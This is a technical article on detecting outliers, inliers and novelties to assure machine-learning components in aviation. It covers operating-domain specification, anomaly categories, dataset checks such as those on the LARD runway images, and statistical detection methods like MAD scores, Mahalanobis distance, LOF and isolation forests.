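# Outlier, inlier and novelty detection for assuring machine-learning systems in safety-critical use

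## What outliers, inliers and novelties are

Outlier, inlier and novelty detection is the search for data that does not belong with the data engineers used to build and test a system. It has a long history in statistics and became a safety matter with machine learning, in which engineers fit a mathematical function, the model, to many examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Such models read traffic signs for driverless cars, and aviation developers want to use them to space landing aircraft and to find damage in X-rays of aircraft structures. The case for trusting these models rests largely on tests with sampled data, which cover only inputs like those in the sample. Engineers therefore check the training data for items that do not belong before they fit the model, and they check incoming inputs in the same way once the system is in service.

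### What a test on sampled data can warrant

A distribution gives the probability that the next input will fall in any given region of possible inputs. Developers of learned systems often assume that training, test and operational data are all drawn independently from the same distribution. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) call this the closed-world assumption in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*. Where it holds, test results also apply in operation. For example, if a model makes no errors on 3,000 test inputs, its true error rate is probably below 0.1 per cent, since a model with a higher rate would pass such a test less than one time in twenty.

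This figure is an average over the distribution, so it can hide a type of input that the model always gets wrong. Suppose that one input in 2,000 is a picture taken at night, and that the model gets every night picture wrong and all other pictures right. Its true error rate is then 0.05 per cent, well within the bound, and about one time in five a test with 3,000 inputs will contain no night pictures. If the operator later runs the system only after dark, the error rate rises to 100 per cent, even though the test result was correct for the distribution from which the test data came.

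Data is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it does not come from the distribution that produced the training data. Hodge and colleagues use a vision model trained by day and deployed at night as an example of covariate shift, in which the distribution of the inputs, p(x), changes while the probability of each label given the input, p(y|x), stays the same. In the glossary of its concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines a model's capability to generalise only for unseen data "from the same distribution as the training data set". A model may still be right on data from outside that distribution, but its test results give no reason to expect it.

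A detector checks the assumption for each input. It computes a score s(x) for how unusual the input x is, and flags x when the score exceeds a threshold t. The false alarm rate is the share of acceptable inputs that the detector flags, and the miss rate is the share of inputs deserving a flag that it fails to flag. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses.

The detector doesn't improve the model, which is still as wrong as before on a night picture, but it lets the rest of the system do something else. One of EASA's worked cases concerns a tool that calculates how much distance a controller should leave between two landing aircraft. There was too little data to prove that the learned models were safe for every combination of inputs such as wind, runway, aircraft type and airline, so the developers measured error rates for separate subsets of cases on independent data.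 In use, a selector applies the learned models only where those error rates met the target with enough confidence, and uses conservative models without machine learning for all other cases.

### The operating domain

Engineers can write down the conditions under which a component must work, even though nobody can write down the distribution of everything a camera or an air-data sensor will record. This specification is called the operating domain, or the operational design domain (ODD) in standards. It lists parameters, such as altitude, air temperature or sensor health, with the allowed range of each and, where relevant, how often its values occur.

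An input can leave the training distribution without leaving the operating domain. Hodge and colleagues illustrate this with a traffic-sign detector for a car intended for the European market. A Chinese traffic sign lies outside the domain. A rare European sign lies inside it, even if only a few training images show that sign. The model may also fail to learn another European sign that is present in the training images because of how the developers set up the training. Hodge and colleagues count both European signs as out-of-distribution (OOD) with respect to the model. It is more exact to place both outside the model scope, the set of inputs on which the model is correct, and to use OOD only to describe where the data came from. A detector that compares inputs with the training data has some chance of flagging the rare sign, but much less chance of flagging the one the model failed to learn.

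### The data categories in a take-off example

*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) sorts the data that an airborne machine-learning system can encounter by its position relative to the operating domain. The paper explains its categories with a flight envelope, the allowable combinations of altitude and airspeed for an aircraft. Airspeed is given as a Mach number, the ratio of true airspeed to the local speed of sound.

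One component handles the take-off regime within this envelope. It contains a learned model and the software that prepares the model's inputs and processes its outputs. The component's domain runs from Mach 0 to Mach 0.4 and from −1,300 ft to 15,000 ft. There is too little take-off data from below sea level to train the model there, so the designers give it a smaller domain than the component's, restricted to altitudes of 0 ft and above.

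Nominal data is correct data in the interior of the domain. An edge case lies on the boundary, with exactly one parameter at an extreme of its permitted range. A corner case is best read as having two or more parameters at an extreme. The paper's definition requires only "at least one", which would make every edge case a corner case too, but a later passage on infeasible corner cases uses "two or more". Only the later wording fits the paper's examples and its statement that the categories do not overlap for any one domain. A corner case is feasible if it belongs to the intended function; otherwise it is infeasible and counts as an outlier. For example, Mach 0 at 15,000 ft is infeasible because the aircraft would be standing on a runway at that altitude, and no such runway exists.

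EASA defines "edge case" and "corner case" differently from Kaakai and colleagues. In EASA's glossary, an edge case is a situation that occurs rarely with respect to one parameter, and a corner case is one that occurs rarely with respect to at least two. For example, a take-off from a runway at 7,000 ft may be rare in the data even though it is far from both altitude limits. It could be an edge case under EASA's definition, but Kaakai and colleagues would class it as nominal.

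An outlier is a data point outside the operating domain. EASA's definition is again narrower, covering only points outside the range of at least one parameter. The infeasible corner at Mach 0 and 15,000 ft is within the range of each parameter, so checking one parameter at a time would not flag it. However, EASA allows the range of one parameter to depend on the value of another. If the domain includes such a dependency to exclude this corner, the corner is an outlier under both definitions.

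Which category a point belongs to depends on whose domain is in question, as four points from the example show.

| Mach number and altitude | Category for the model | Category for the component |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 at 0 ft | Edge case | Nominal |
| 0.4 at 0 ft | Corner case | Edge case |
| 0.4 at −1,300 ft | Outlier | Feasible corner case |
| 0 at 15,000 ft | Infeasible corner case, hence outlier | Infeasible corner case, hence outlier |

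The component has to accept the point at Mach 0.4 and −1,300 ft, because it must handle take-off from below sea level, but it has to keep that input from reaching the model, for instance by routing it to an alternative function. A detector that guards the model is therefore right to flag the point, but the flag does not mean that the aircraft has left the component's domain.

An outlier can also reveal a fault in the specification. Heavier aircraft, such as cargo aircraft, often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. If the designers intended the component for them too, a requirement is missing and the upper limit should have been higher, for example Mach 0.5. Points between Mach 0.4 and Mach 0.5 are then outliers under the specification, even though they come from ordinary take-offs. Kaakai and colleagues therefore want engineers to analyse outliers found in service and correct the domain where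 necessary.

An inlier is an erroneous data point that lies inside the domain. In the example, a faulty scaling step turns a record of Mach 0.35 at 20,000 ft, clearly outside the take-off regime, into Mach 0.35 at 2,000 ft, which looks normal. Kaakai and colleagues describe the result as a control value suited to the original point but issued at a low altitude within the take-off envelope. One would expect this if the faulty record had entered the training data with its original label. If the error instead occurs in operation, the model returns a value for 2,000 ft while the aircraft is at 20,000 ft.

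A novelty is a correctly recorded data point that falls inside the domain defined by the parameters engineers listed, but would fall outside it if they had listed one more. Kaakai and colleagues give an example at Mach 0.3 and 14,000 ft, where the model gives the response appropriate to Mach 0.225 at the same altitude. The missing parameter is air temperature. Sound travels faster in warmer air, so the same true airspeed corresponds to a lower Mach number, and the relation between Mach number and correct response in the training data no longer holds. The figures are only schematic, because at constant airspeed, temperature alone could lower Mach 0.3 to Mach 0.225 only if the air at 14,000 ft were at roughly 190 °C instead of the standard −13 °C. The mechanism is real, however, and detectors may miss novelties altogether because such points pass every check on the listed parameters.

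Kaakai and colleagues group outliers, inliers and novelties as anomalies and leave a formal treatment of the categories to later work. For a short version, let D be the operating domain and x the recorded values of the listed parameters.

- For an outlier, x lies outside D.
- For an inlier, x lies inside D, but an error in handling the data has made x differ from the true value x\*. The true value may itself lie inside or outside D.
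- For a novelty, x lies inside D and is accurate, but there is an unlisted parameter with value z such that the pair (x, z) lies outside D′, the domain as it would read with that parameter included.

An onboard computer can hold x and D and use them to find outliers. It can't access x\* unless a second source supplies it, and it can't access D′ because nobody has written it down.

### The same words in other fields

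The aviation terms have other meanings in statistics and machine learning. In statistics, an outlier is an observation that lies far from the rest of its sample, whether or not it falls within a specification of permitted conditions. It may result from ordinary random variation or from a mistake in measuring or recording. A single genuine take-off at −1,300 ft among hundreds at sea level could be an outlier in this sense, even though it is within the operating domain of the component in the example and is the kind of data its developers lack.

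The aviation meaning of "inlier" is close to its meaning in official statistics. *Problems with Inliers*, a US Bureau of the Census paper by Winkler, defined an inlier as a wrong value that lies among the bulk of the data rather than in the tails. Eurostat's *Glossary:Outlier* (2021) uses the word in the same sense. Winkler's example is a value reported in degrees Fahrenheit instead of Celsius. EASA's glossary repeats this example almost word for word, but refers to the operating domain instead of the distribution.

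The example also shows that the same mistake can produce either kind of anomaly. A mild day of 68 °F, entered as 68 °C, is hotter than any weather on Earth, so a range check will catch it. A cold day of 35 °F, which is just under 2 °C, becomes a hot but believable 35 °C. Winkler's usual remedy is to add information that makes the error stand out, such as the same respondent's figures from the previous year. Hodge and colleagues list a Celsius–Fahrenheit mix-up between two software modules among the causes of covariate shift. A unit error in one record produces at most one bad point, but a module that repeats the error on every input changes the whole distribution.

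In machine learning, "inlier" has the opposite meaning. *Novelty and Outlier Detection*, part of the documentation for the common software library scikit-learn, uses "inliers" to mean the points that the software accepts as normal. The software labels them 1 and labels outliers −1. The label depends on a score and a threshold, and does not show whether a value is correct. The take-off record with the false altitude of 2,000 ft could well receive the label 1. It would then be an inlier in both senses, as an error that lies among normal values and as a point that the software accepts.

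"Novelty" also has different meanings in scikit-learn and in aviation. In scikit-learn, outlier detection works on training data that already contains outliers, while novelty detection uses clean training data to determine whether a new observation is an outlier. A novelty is then an outlier that appears after training. Novelties may form a dense cluster if it lies where the training data is sparse. A fleet of cargo aircraft taking off at Mach 0.45 might appear as such a cluster. The aviation novelty at Mach 0.3 and 14,000 ft need not look new, because its listed values can be common in the training set. A supplier who reports that a system "includes novelty detection" has therefore not shown that it can find novelties in the aviation sense.

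Hodge and colleagues use "generalized OOD" as an umbrella term for outlier, novelty and anomaly detection and for open-set recognition, the task of recognising that an input belongs to none of the known classes. The term suits a broad survey of methods but suits a safety argument less well, because a wrong unit, an unlisted parameter and a flight beyond the envelope call for different remedies.

The aviation terms are still being standardised. Kaakai and colleagues intended them for guidance that a joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, has been preparing. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) opened the draft for comment, and the committee's slides from the same month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication.

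### The three anomalies compared

Kaakai and colleagues require developers to keep all three kinds of anomaly out of the training data. To protect the system in operation, they use input filtering and OOD detection against outliers, and cross-checking of dissimilar inputs against inliers. Their main measure against novelties is a thorough search for the right parameters at design time. The table follows their analysis and adds the effects on training.

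| Anomaly | Where it arises | What reveals it | What it does to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier | Operation beyond the specified conditions, or a domain with limits that are too narrow | A check of the listed parameters against the domain; an OOD detector on the inputs | In training, it pulls the fit towards behaviour outside the intended function. In operation, it can cause a malfunction. |
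| Inlier | Errors in data handling, such as wrong units, scaling or normalisation | A second, independent source for the same quantity | In training, it supplies a false example. In operation, it leads to an incorrect response to a plausible input. |
| Novelty | A domain description that lacks a relevant parameter | Testing, validation of the domain or analysis of service data; sometimes an output beyond its permitted range | In training, it mixes conditions that call for different responses. In operation, it leads to a response that fits the listed parameters and is wrong for the actual conditions. |

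## Specifying the operating domain that a detector guards

A detector can check an input against the operating domain only if the domain's definition lists the parameters that matter. Engineers need this list before they collect data, because it determines which data to collect. The concept of an operating domain comes from the car industry, where an operational design domain (ODD) describes the conditions for a whole driving system. EASA uses "ODD" only for the learned component within a system, and calls the conditions for the whole system the "operational domain".

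### Listing the parameters

Kaakai and colleagues sort the parameters into three groups. Environmental parameters describe conditions outside the aircraft, such as air temperature, wind and dust. For a camera, they also include brightness, contrast and blur. Operational parameters, such as altitude, Mach number and pitch, describe the aircraft itself. System-health parameters specify which faults the component must tolerate, such as a failed sensor or a damaged control surface. They are needed to decide whether data from a failing sensor counts as an outlier.

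Engineers cannot tell from the groups when the list is complete. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) propose a procedure for finding the parameters. They start from a concept of operations, which describes who will use the system and for what, and includes scenarios in which the system leaves its intended conditions. They then divide the surroundings into six layers, a method borrowed from the car industry, and look for relevant elements in each. They refine the result using published standards and expert review. Each row of the final table marks a condition as included or excluded and gives its values and units. For a learned component, two more columns record how the values are distributed and which sensor supplies them.

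Developers who use this table assume that any attribute missing from it has no effect on the system. Novelties arise when that assumption is wrong, so Werner and colleagues want developers to validate it. Developers can safely omit a parameter z if it adds no information about the correct output y once the listed parameters x are known, that is, if p(y|x, z) = p(y|x). Air temperature fails this condition in the take-off example.

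Werner and colleagues tried their procedure on PYCASX, a program that warns pilots of imminent mid-air collisions and uses neural networks to compress large tables of precalculated advice. Their table of the operating domain for the component that gives horizontal advice has 18 entries, although they count 16 in the text. An earlier domain for the same task, from the MLEAP consortium, has six, which cover the time to loss of separation, the distance between the two aircraft, and their speeds and angles. The longer list also includes the type of aircraft and how fast the pilot's aircraft can turn. If the type of aircraft were not specified, helicopter flights could enter a dataset meant for aeroplanes.

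Some entries describe research assumptions rather than real flights. The table sets the pilot's reaction time and the satellite position error to zero, so every encounter with a human pilot is, strictly speaking, outside the domain. The distribution column is blank except for constants, because Werner and colleagues intend to fill it in after collecting the data. Developers should specify the distributions first, because a dataset will always match a distribution copied from it, whatever the aircraft later encounters.

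### Why separate ranges are not enough

Separate ranges for each parameter can admit impossible combinations, as with the take-off at Mach 0 and 15,000 ft. The domain of PYCASX's horizontal component allows speeds up to 600 knots for each aircraft, distances up to 122,000 ft and times to loss of separation from 0 to 60 seconds. A record with an intruder 100,000 ft away and 10 seconds to loss of separation falls within all three ranges. But the aircraft would have to approach each other at about 5,900 knots, nearly five times the 1,200 knots that their speed limits allow, so the record must contain an error. Werner and colleagues acknowledge that their table cannot express conditions that involve several parameters.

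The problem gets worse as the number of parameters grows. Suppose that the possible combinations form an ellipsoid that just touches both limits of every range. It fills 79 per cent of the box defined by the ranges for two parameters, 8 per cent for six, and less than 0.004 per cent for fourteen. Real domains have other shapes. Using fourteen parameters is not unusual; *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) describes a model that uses fourteen flight parameters, each at 25 successive moments.

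A specification can make the limits on one parameter depend on the value of another. *LARD 2.0* (2026), a revised collection of runway images for developing landing systems, divides the approach into three segments by distance and sets separate yaw and roll limits for each. The domain can also be derived from recorded data, as *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) proposes. This can capture dependencies that nobody thought to write down, but it can also carry gaps in the recordings over into the domain. Werner and colleagues find it unclear whether EASA permits a domain based on collected data, so they derive theirs only from requirements and functions. Their table arranges attributes in a hierarchy, whereas *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) argues that complex domains need more general concepts than tree-like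 structures.

### Allocating the domain to the component and the model

Kaakai and colleagues treat the domain like other aviation requirements. Engineers define it for the whole product and then allocate all or part of it to each subsystem, component and model.

The parameters can change when a system's operating domain is narrowed to that of a component. The vertical component of PYCASX needs the difference in altitude between two aircraft, not the altitude of each. Werner and colleagues therefore replace the system's altitude range of 10,000 to 66,000 ft with a relative altitude of up to 10,000 ft in either direction. This limit follows from the system's other limits, since two aircraft approaching each other vertically at 5,000 ft per minute each will together cover 10,000 ft in the 60 seconds considered. They drop latitude and longitude because the component's advice does not depend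 on them. They keep flight rules because these influence how aircraft behave, and therefore which encounters the dataset should contain.

*Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* allows a model's domain to be narrowed where the model behaves poorly, as well as where data are scarce, as in the take-off example. It requires the component to output a validity flag that is true inside the domain and false outside it, a requirement that engineers can test directly. Excluding conditions where the model behaves poorly needs caution, because developers can improve its reported error rate by declaring its failures out of domain. Excluding them makes the helicopter safer only if the crew or another function can manage without the estimate whenever the flag is false.

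A model's domain can also be wider than the system's. Kaakai and colleagues allow this for robustness, and Werner and colleagues note that training on a broader range of data can improve performance.

Model developers who discover that the operating domain must be restricted have to negotiate the restriction with the system's designers, who must then take it into account. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen et al., 2024) describes a model that draws a box around the runway in a camera image. The model cannot determine which of two parallel runways the aircraft should land on, so the paper limits the domain to approaches with only one candidate runway.

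### Turning the domain into data requirements

The next step is to turn the domain into requirements that a dataset can pass or fail. Cappi and colleagues use four:

- The data source is suitable, for example because synthetic images are close enough to real ones.
- The data is complete, meaning that it covers the domain.
- The data is representative, meaning that each parameter covers its full range and follows its specified distribution.
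- The data is accurate, including its labels.

Hodge and colleagues also require relevance, meaning that the training data contains nothing from outside the domain.

The definition of representative data applies to one parameter at a time, which can hide a serious mismatch. Cappi and colleagues note that Toulouse and Montreal have different weather. Suppose a specification calls for half of the images to come from each airport and for 10 per cent of all images to show snow, nearly all at Montreal. A dataset with all of its snow at Toulouse would match both percentages. Engineers can find the mistake only by checking the joint distribution, which here is the share of images for each combination of airport and weather. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) goes further and bases a component's performance requirements on the joint distribution of inputs and outputs.

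Cappi and colleagues applied their requirements to the first version of LARD, which consists mostly of synthetic images. They compared the position, shape and size of the runway in the training and test images and found broadly similar distributions. Few images showed a large runway, which could affect the model when the aircraft is close. The comparison relies on the test set representing the domain, but most test images came from the same generator as the training images, so it would miss any gap that the two sets share.

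### Domains for images

Pixel values do not directly record altitude or weather, so limits on these conditions have to be translated into properties of the image. Geometric limits are the easiest to translate. For example, engineers can turn a limit on the distance to a runway into a limit on the runway's width in the image. In a simple camera model, a runway of width W at distance d appears about fW/d pixels wide, where f is the focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a 45 m wide runway appears about 16 pixels wide at 3 nautical miles and 49 pixels wide at 1 nautical mile.

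No such formula exists for "clear daylight", one of the conditions in Cappi and colleagues' domain. They suggest translating weather into properties such as contrast and brightness, and justifying each translation. But a clear winter afternoon and an overcast noon can have the same brightness, so a limit on brightness will reject some images from inside the domain and accept others from outside it. A weather report or a separate visibility sensor may be a better source.

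Cappi and colleagues added the condition because their image generator, Google Earth Studio, could not produce bad weather or realistic night scenes, not because of an operational need. They later added Microsoft Flight Simulator, which can vary weather and lighting, and called the restriction obsolete. But they left the comparison of synthetic and real images to future work. Extending the domain to fog would require evidence that simulated fog affects the model in the same way as real fog.

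### Operating domain, training distribution and model scope

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) distinguish three regions of possible inputs: the operating domain, the training distribution and the model scope. They choose to draw the last two inside the operating domain, but explain that training data can come from outside the domain and that a model can also be correct there.

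Gaps inside the domain can need different remedies. In the traffic-sign example, more data may help with the rare sign, while the sign that the model failed to learn may need a different model or training method. Hodge and colleagues also point out that at the highest level of driving automation the domain covers the whole world, so a domain check would reject nothing.

The three regions can disagree in six ways if none of them has to contain another. The table gives invented examples for a runway detector trained on clear-weather images, whose domain allows approaches up to 4° either side of the centreline.

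| Operating domain | Training distribution | Model scope | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside | Inside | Outside | A common view in which the model draws its box around a taxiway |
| Inside | Outside | Inside | A desert runway, unlike any in training, that the model finds |
| Inside | Outside | Outside | A runway with an unusual surface that the model misses |
| Outside | Inside | Inside | An approach at 5°, common in training, in which the model finds the runway |
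| Outside | Inside | Outside | Another approach at 5° in which the model misses the runway |
| Outside | Outside | Inside | A runway in thin haze that the model finds |

A perfect domain check would reject the last three examples, including two that the model gets right. A perfect comparison with the training distribution would reject the desert runway, the unusual surface and the haze, but neither method would catch the taxiway error.

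The cases in the two rows with training data from outside the domain do occur in practice. Dario and colleagues checked the LARD training images against the landing cone that Cappi and colleagues had specified, which limits three parameters of the aircraft's position and three of its orientation. Of the 12,212 images, 7,868 (64 per cent) were inside the cone. The check covered only the cone because the image records contain no weather or lighting information. Further conditions could only exclude more images, so at most 64 per cent are inside the full domain.

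Cappi and colleagues found that the training images covered the whole cone, but a dataset can cover a domain completely and still contain thousands of images from outside it. Developers therefore need to check relevance as well as completeness.

Dario and colleagues removed the other 4,344 images before training. This agrees with the rule that outliers should stay out of the training data, although images just beyond a limit might have made the model more reliable near it. Developers who want to keep such images can specify a wider domain for the model. If they keep the images without widening the domain, a detector trained on them may treat views from outside the landing cone as normal.

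### Revising the domain

Engineers can find some mistakes in a domain by comparing its conditions with each other. Cappi and colleagues measure distance to the aiming point, which is 300 m beyond the start of the runway, and allow distances down to 0.08 nautical miles, or about 150 m. At that distance the aircraft is already over the runway, so its forward-facing camera cannot see the whole runway, even though another condition requires it to. *LARD 2.0* measures from the start of the runway and ends the approach 280 m before it. It also allows pitch between −15° and +5°, instead of between −8° and 0°, and narrows the lateral range from 4° to 3° on either side. The 64 per cent figure therefore applies only to the old limits.

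Missing parameters are harder to find. Engineers can search test results and service records for errors that the listed parameters do not explain. For example, a take-off model might be wrong in 2 per cent of cases overall, but in 8 per cent on the hottest fifth of days and 0.5 per cent on all others. If the difference remains among take-offs at similar Mach numbers and altitudes, air temperature is a strong candidate for the list. It could still be a proxy for another factor, such as the airports where hot days are common. This analysis is possible only if the aircraft records temperature even though the model does not use it, and engineers can later establish the correct output.

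When engineers add a parameter or change a limit, they have to revisit earlier work. Hodge and colleagues note that changes in operation can require developers to retrain the model and its detector and update the safety case.

| Change to the domain | Data | Training | Calibration | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wider limit | Collect data from the added region | Retrain if the model is to work there | Add calibration data from the region and reset the threshold | Test the added region; if the model is retrained, repeat the old tests too |
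| New parameter | Find its value for each old record, or discard the record; remove records outside the new limits | Retrain, with the parameter as an input if the correct output depends on it | Reset the threshold using records inside the new limits; find a sensor for the parameter | Measure error rates across the parameter's range |
| Narrower limit | Remove records outside it | Retrain, or keep the model if it performs well enough | Reset the threshold, because the set of acceptable inputs has changed | Recalculate error rates from the remaining tests |

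Even narrowing the domain can weaken the evidence. As explained earlier, 3,000 tests without an error suggest a true error rate below 0.1 per cent. If only 64 per cent of those tests fall inside the new limits, 1,920 remain and the bound rises to about 0.16 per cent. If developers chose the new limits after seeing where the model failed, the remaining tests will also overstate its performance, so the developers need new test data.

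## Finding outliers in training data and deciding what to do with them

Once the operating domain is written down, developers can check the training data against it. They also look for unusual records, because the domain may have the wrong limits and its parameters do not describe everything in an image. An unusual record can lie inside the domain and a common one outside it, so statistical methods can only suggest which records to examine. Engineers have to decide what to do with each one. The methods below are ordered roughly by how much work they take.

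### Range and rule checks

A range check flags a record if any parameter x_j lies outside its permitted interval [a_j, b_j]. Rule checks cover combinations of parameters. For instance, a limit on distance divided by time would catch the impossible closing speed in the collision-avoidance example. Engineers can also check how measurements change over time. Forschungszentrum Jülich's *Data Quality*, part of the guide to a database of ozone measurements, describes automated tests for out-of-range values, sudden steps and unrealistically long periods of constant values.

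These checks need little computation and work even when outliers are common. In the LARD dataset, for example, 36 per cent of the training images came from outside the specified landing cone, and methods that look for isolated points could easily treat such a large group as normal. However, range and rule checks depend on correct limits and work only for recorded parameters.

### Scores for a single parameter

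Suppose a sensor gives the readings 10, 11, 12, 10, 11, 12, 11, 50 and 52. The ordinary z-score, z = (x − x̄)/s, measures how many standard deviations s a reading x lies from the mean x̄. A common rule flags readings with a score above 3 or below −3. Here the mean is 19.9 and the standard deviation is 17.7, so the rule flags neither 50, which scores 1.7, nor 52, which scores 1.8.

The rule fails because the two bad readings inflate the mean and standard deviation used to score them. Statisticians call this masking, because the outliers hide each other. Without both readings, the mean would be 11 and the standard deviation 0.8. If only 50 were missing from the list, the score for 52 would rise to 2.5.

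That is still below 3, because a single outlier also inflates the standard deviation. Iglewicz and Hoaglin (1993), in *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*, point out that no z-score in a sample of n readings can exceed (n − 1)/√n. For nine readings this limit is 2.67, so the rule cannot flag any of them, however extreme.

They recommend a modified score based on the median:

M = 0.6745 (x − median)/MAD

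MAD is the median absolute deviation, the median of the distances between the readings and their median. The factor 0.6745 makes M comparable to a z-score when the data follows a normal distribution. In the example, the median is 11 and the MAD is 1, so the readings 52 and 50 score about 28 and 26, while no good reading scores above 0.7. Iglewicz and Hoaglin suggest a cut-off of 3.5.

A single reading, if extreme enough, can shift the mean and standard deviation by any amount. The median and the MAD stay within bounds as long as fewer than half of the readings are bad, which here means at most four of the nine. If five of the nine were near 50, the good readings would look like outliers. The modified score also fails when more than half of the readings are identical, because the MAD is then zero. This can easily happen with rounded values or a parameter such as flap setting.

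The cut-off assumes roughly normal data, and on skewed data it flags many correct readings in the longer tail. Even with perfectly normal data, about 465 of every million correct readings lie beyond 3.5. Boxplots also flag correct readings. They flag anything more than 1.5 times the interquartile range (the distance between the lower and upper quartiles) beyond the nearer quartile. Iglewicz and Hoaglin report that this rule flags at least one reading in 23 per cent of clean normal samples of 20, and in 52 per cent of samples of 100. They accept such loose rules for choosing which readings to investigate, but want a formal, conservative rule for discarding data.

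### Robust Mahalanobis distance

Scores for single parameters miss records in which each value is ordinary but the combination is not. ISO's *Statistical interpretation of data*, a standard on detecting outliers, deals mainly with one variable at a time and gives only some guidance for several. The usual measure for several variables is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes correlations into account. Its square is

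d²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where μ is the centre of the data and Σ its covariance matrix, which describes how the parameters vary together.

Suppose two parameters, such as engine torque and fuel flow, have a correlation of 0.9 and are both measured in standard deviations from their means. The records (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the mean in each parameter, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 4.2 and 80. The second distance is much larger because high torque with low fuel flow is unlikely given the correlation. For normally distributed data with two parameters, 97.5 per cent of records have a squared distance below 7.4, so a cut-off at that value would flag only the second record.

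Masking occurs here too if outliers influence μ and Σ. The minimum covariance determinant method avoids this by estimating both from the most tightly packed subset of the data, often just over half of it. The algorithm computes μ and Σ from a random subset, selects the records with the smallest distances, and recomputes μ and Σ from those records. It repeats the selection and recomputation until the determinant of Σ stops falling. It does this from many random starts and keeps the result with the smallest determinant.

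The method assumes that correct data forms a single, roughly elliptical cloud. If the data covers several flight phases, the best subset may describe only the most common one, and correct records from the other phases then look like outliers. The method also needs many more records than parameters, and it fails if one parameter is an exact linear function of others, because Σ then has no inverse.

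### Nearest neighbours and the local outlier factor

Nearest-neighbour methods do not assume that the data have a particular shape. The simplest score is the distance from a record to its kth nearest neighbour, which this section calls the kNN score. When one cut-off is used for all the data, this score tends to flag correct records in sparsely covered regions and to miss errors close to a dense group.

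The local outlier factor (LOF) corrects for this by comparing the density around a record with the density around its neighbours. It has three steps:

- For each neighbour o of x, take the reachability distance r(x, o), which is the larger of the distance between x and o and the distance from o to its own kth neighbour.
- Compute the local density ρ(x) as 1 divided by the average of r(x, o) over the k nearest neighbours of x.
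- Divide the average density of the neighbours by ρ(x) to obtain LOF(x).

A value near 1 means that x lies in a region about as dense as its neighbours' regions. Much larger values suggest an outlier.

The result can depend heavily on k. In the sensor example with k = 1, 50 and 52 are each other's only neighbour, so their densities are equal and LOF gives 52 a score of 1. With k = 3, two of its three neighbours are good readings and the score rises to about 27. Larger groups of similar errors need a larger k, but developers do not know in advance how large these groups are.

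Both methods also depend on how distance is defined. If altitude is in feet and speed is a Mach number, altitude accounts for almost all of the distance between records, so developers have to rescale the parameters first. With many irrelevant parameters, all records become nearly equidistant.

### Isolation forest

An isolation forest uses random cuts instead of distances. Each tree starts with a random sample of the data. The algorithm chooses a parameter at random, then a random cutting point between its lowest and highest values, and repeats this on each part until every record is alone or the tree reaches a depth limit. Outliers should need few cuts. With h̄(x) as the average number of cuts over all trees and c(n) as the expected number for a sample of n records, the score is

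s(x) = 2^(−h̄(x)/c(n))

Scores close to 1 indicate outliers, and scores well below 0.5 indicate ordinary records.

In the sensor example, the first cut falls between 12 and 50 about 90 per cent of the time, since that gap covers 38 of the 42 units between the lowest and highest readings. The next cut on that side separates 50 from 52, so 52 needs about two cuts on average and scores about 0.7. The nearby reading of 50 adds only one cut. Small samples reduce masking further, because each tree then contains few members of a group of errors.

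The isolation forest is fast on large datasets and needs no rescaling, but each cut uses only one parameter. The record with high torque and low fuel flow has an ordinary value for each parameter on its own, so the forest may need many cuts to isolate it.

### Distances between images

Distances between pixel values are of little use for images because a slight camera movement changes most of the pixels. Developers can instead pass each image through a neural network, use the output of a late layer as a feature vector φ(x), and apply a kNN score, LOF or the Mahalanobis distance to these vectors. For *ADBench*, a large comparison of outlier detectors, Han, Hu and colleagues (2022) prepared images this way with a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

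This works only if images that differ in relevant ways also have different features. A network trained on everyday photographs might respond strongly to the colour of the sky and weakly to a missing runway marking.

Training the network on the dataset under inspection creates another problem. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) define memorisation as the increase in the probability that a model labels a training example correctly when that example is included in its training data. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, they found 18,099 training images with a memorisation estimate above 0.25. They then trained one network on all the images, kept its features fixed, and retrained only the last layer on different subsets. This time, only 38 images exceeded 0.25. They conclude that the network had already placed memorised images close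 to other images of the same class.

A distance score could miss outliers if its features come from a network trained on the same images. This risk is inferred from work that did not test outlier detection. Developers can reduce it by using a network trained on other data, or by dividing the dataset into parts and scoring each part with a network trained on the rest.

### How the methods compare

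Han and colleagues ran 98,436 experiments to test 30 algorithms on 57 datasets. Fourteen of the algorithms needed no labelled anomalies. Each algorithm learned from 70 per cent of the data, including its anomalies, and scored the other 30 per cent. The main measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal record. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50 per cent.

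None of the 14 unlabelled methods was statistically better than all the others. Clearer differences appeared when Han and colleagues generated particular kinds of anomaly:

- LOF was best for local anomalies, which deviate only from their neighbourhood.
- The kNN score was best for global anomalies, spread over slightly more than the full range of the data.
- LOF did poorly on clustered anomalies, which resemble each other.

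They also copied the anomalies up to six times to imitate repeated recording errors. With six copies, the AUROC of the methods that use no labels fell by a median of 16 per cent, which is consistent with the masking in the sensor example.

A few labels improved detection considerably. With 1 per cent of the anomalies labelled, methods that combine labelled and unlabelled data reached a median AUROC of 76 per cent, compared with 61 per cent for fully supervised methods. Engineers could therefore use their first review decisions to improve the next search. However, most methods that used labels did worse than LOF on local anomalies, perhaps because a few examples cannot represent all the ways a record can differ from its neighbours.

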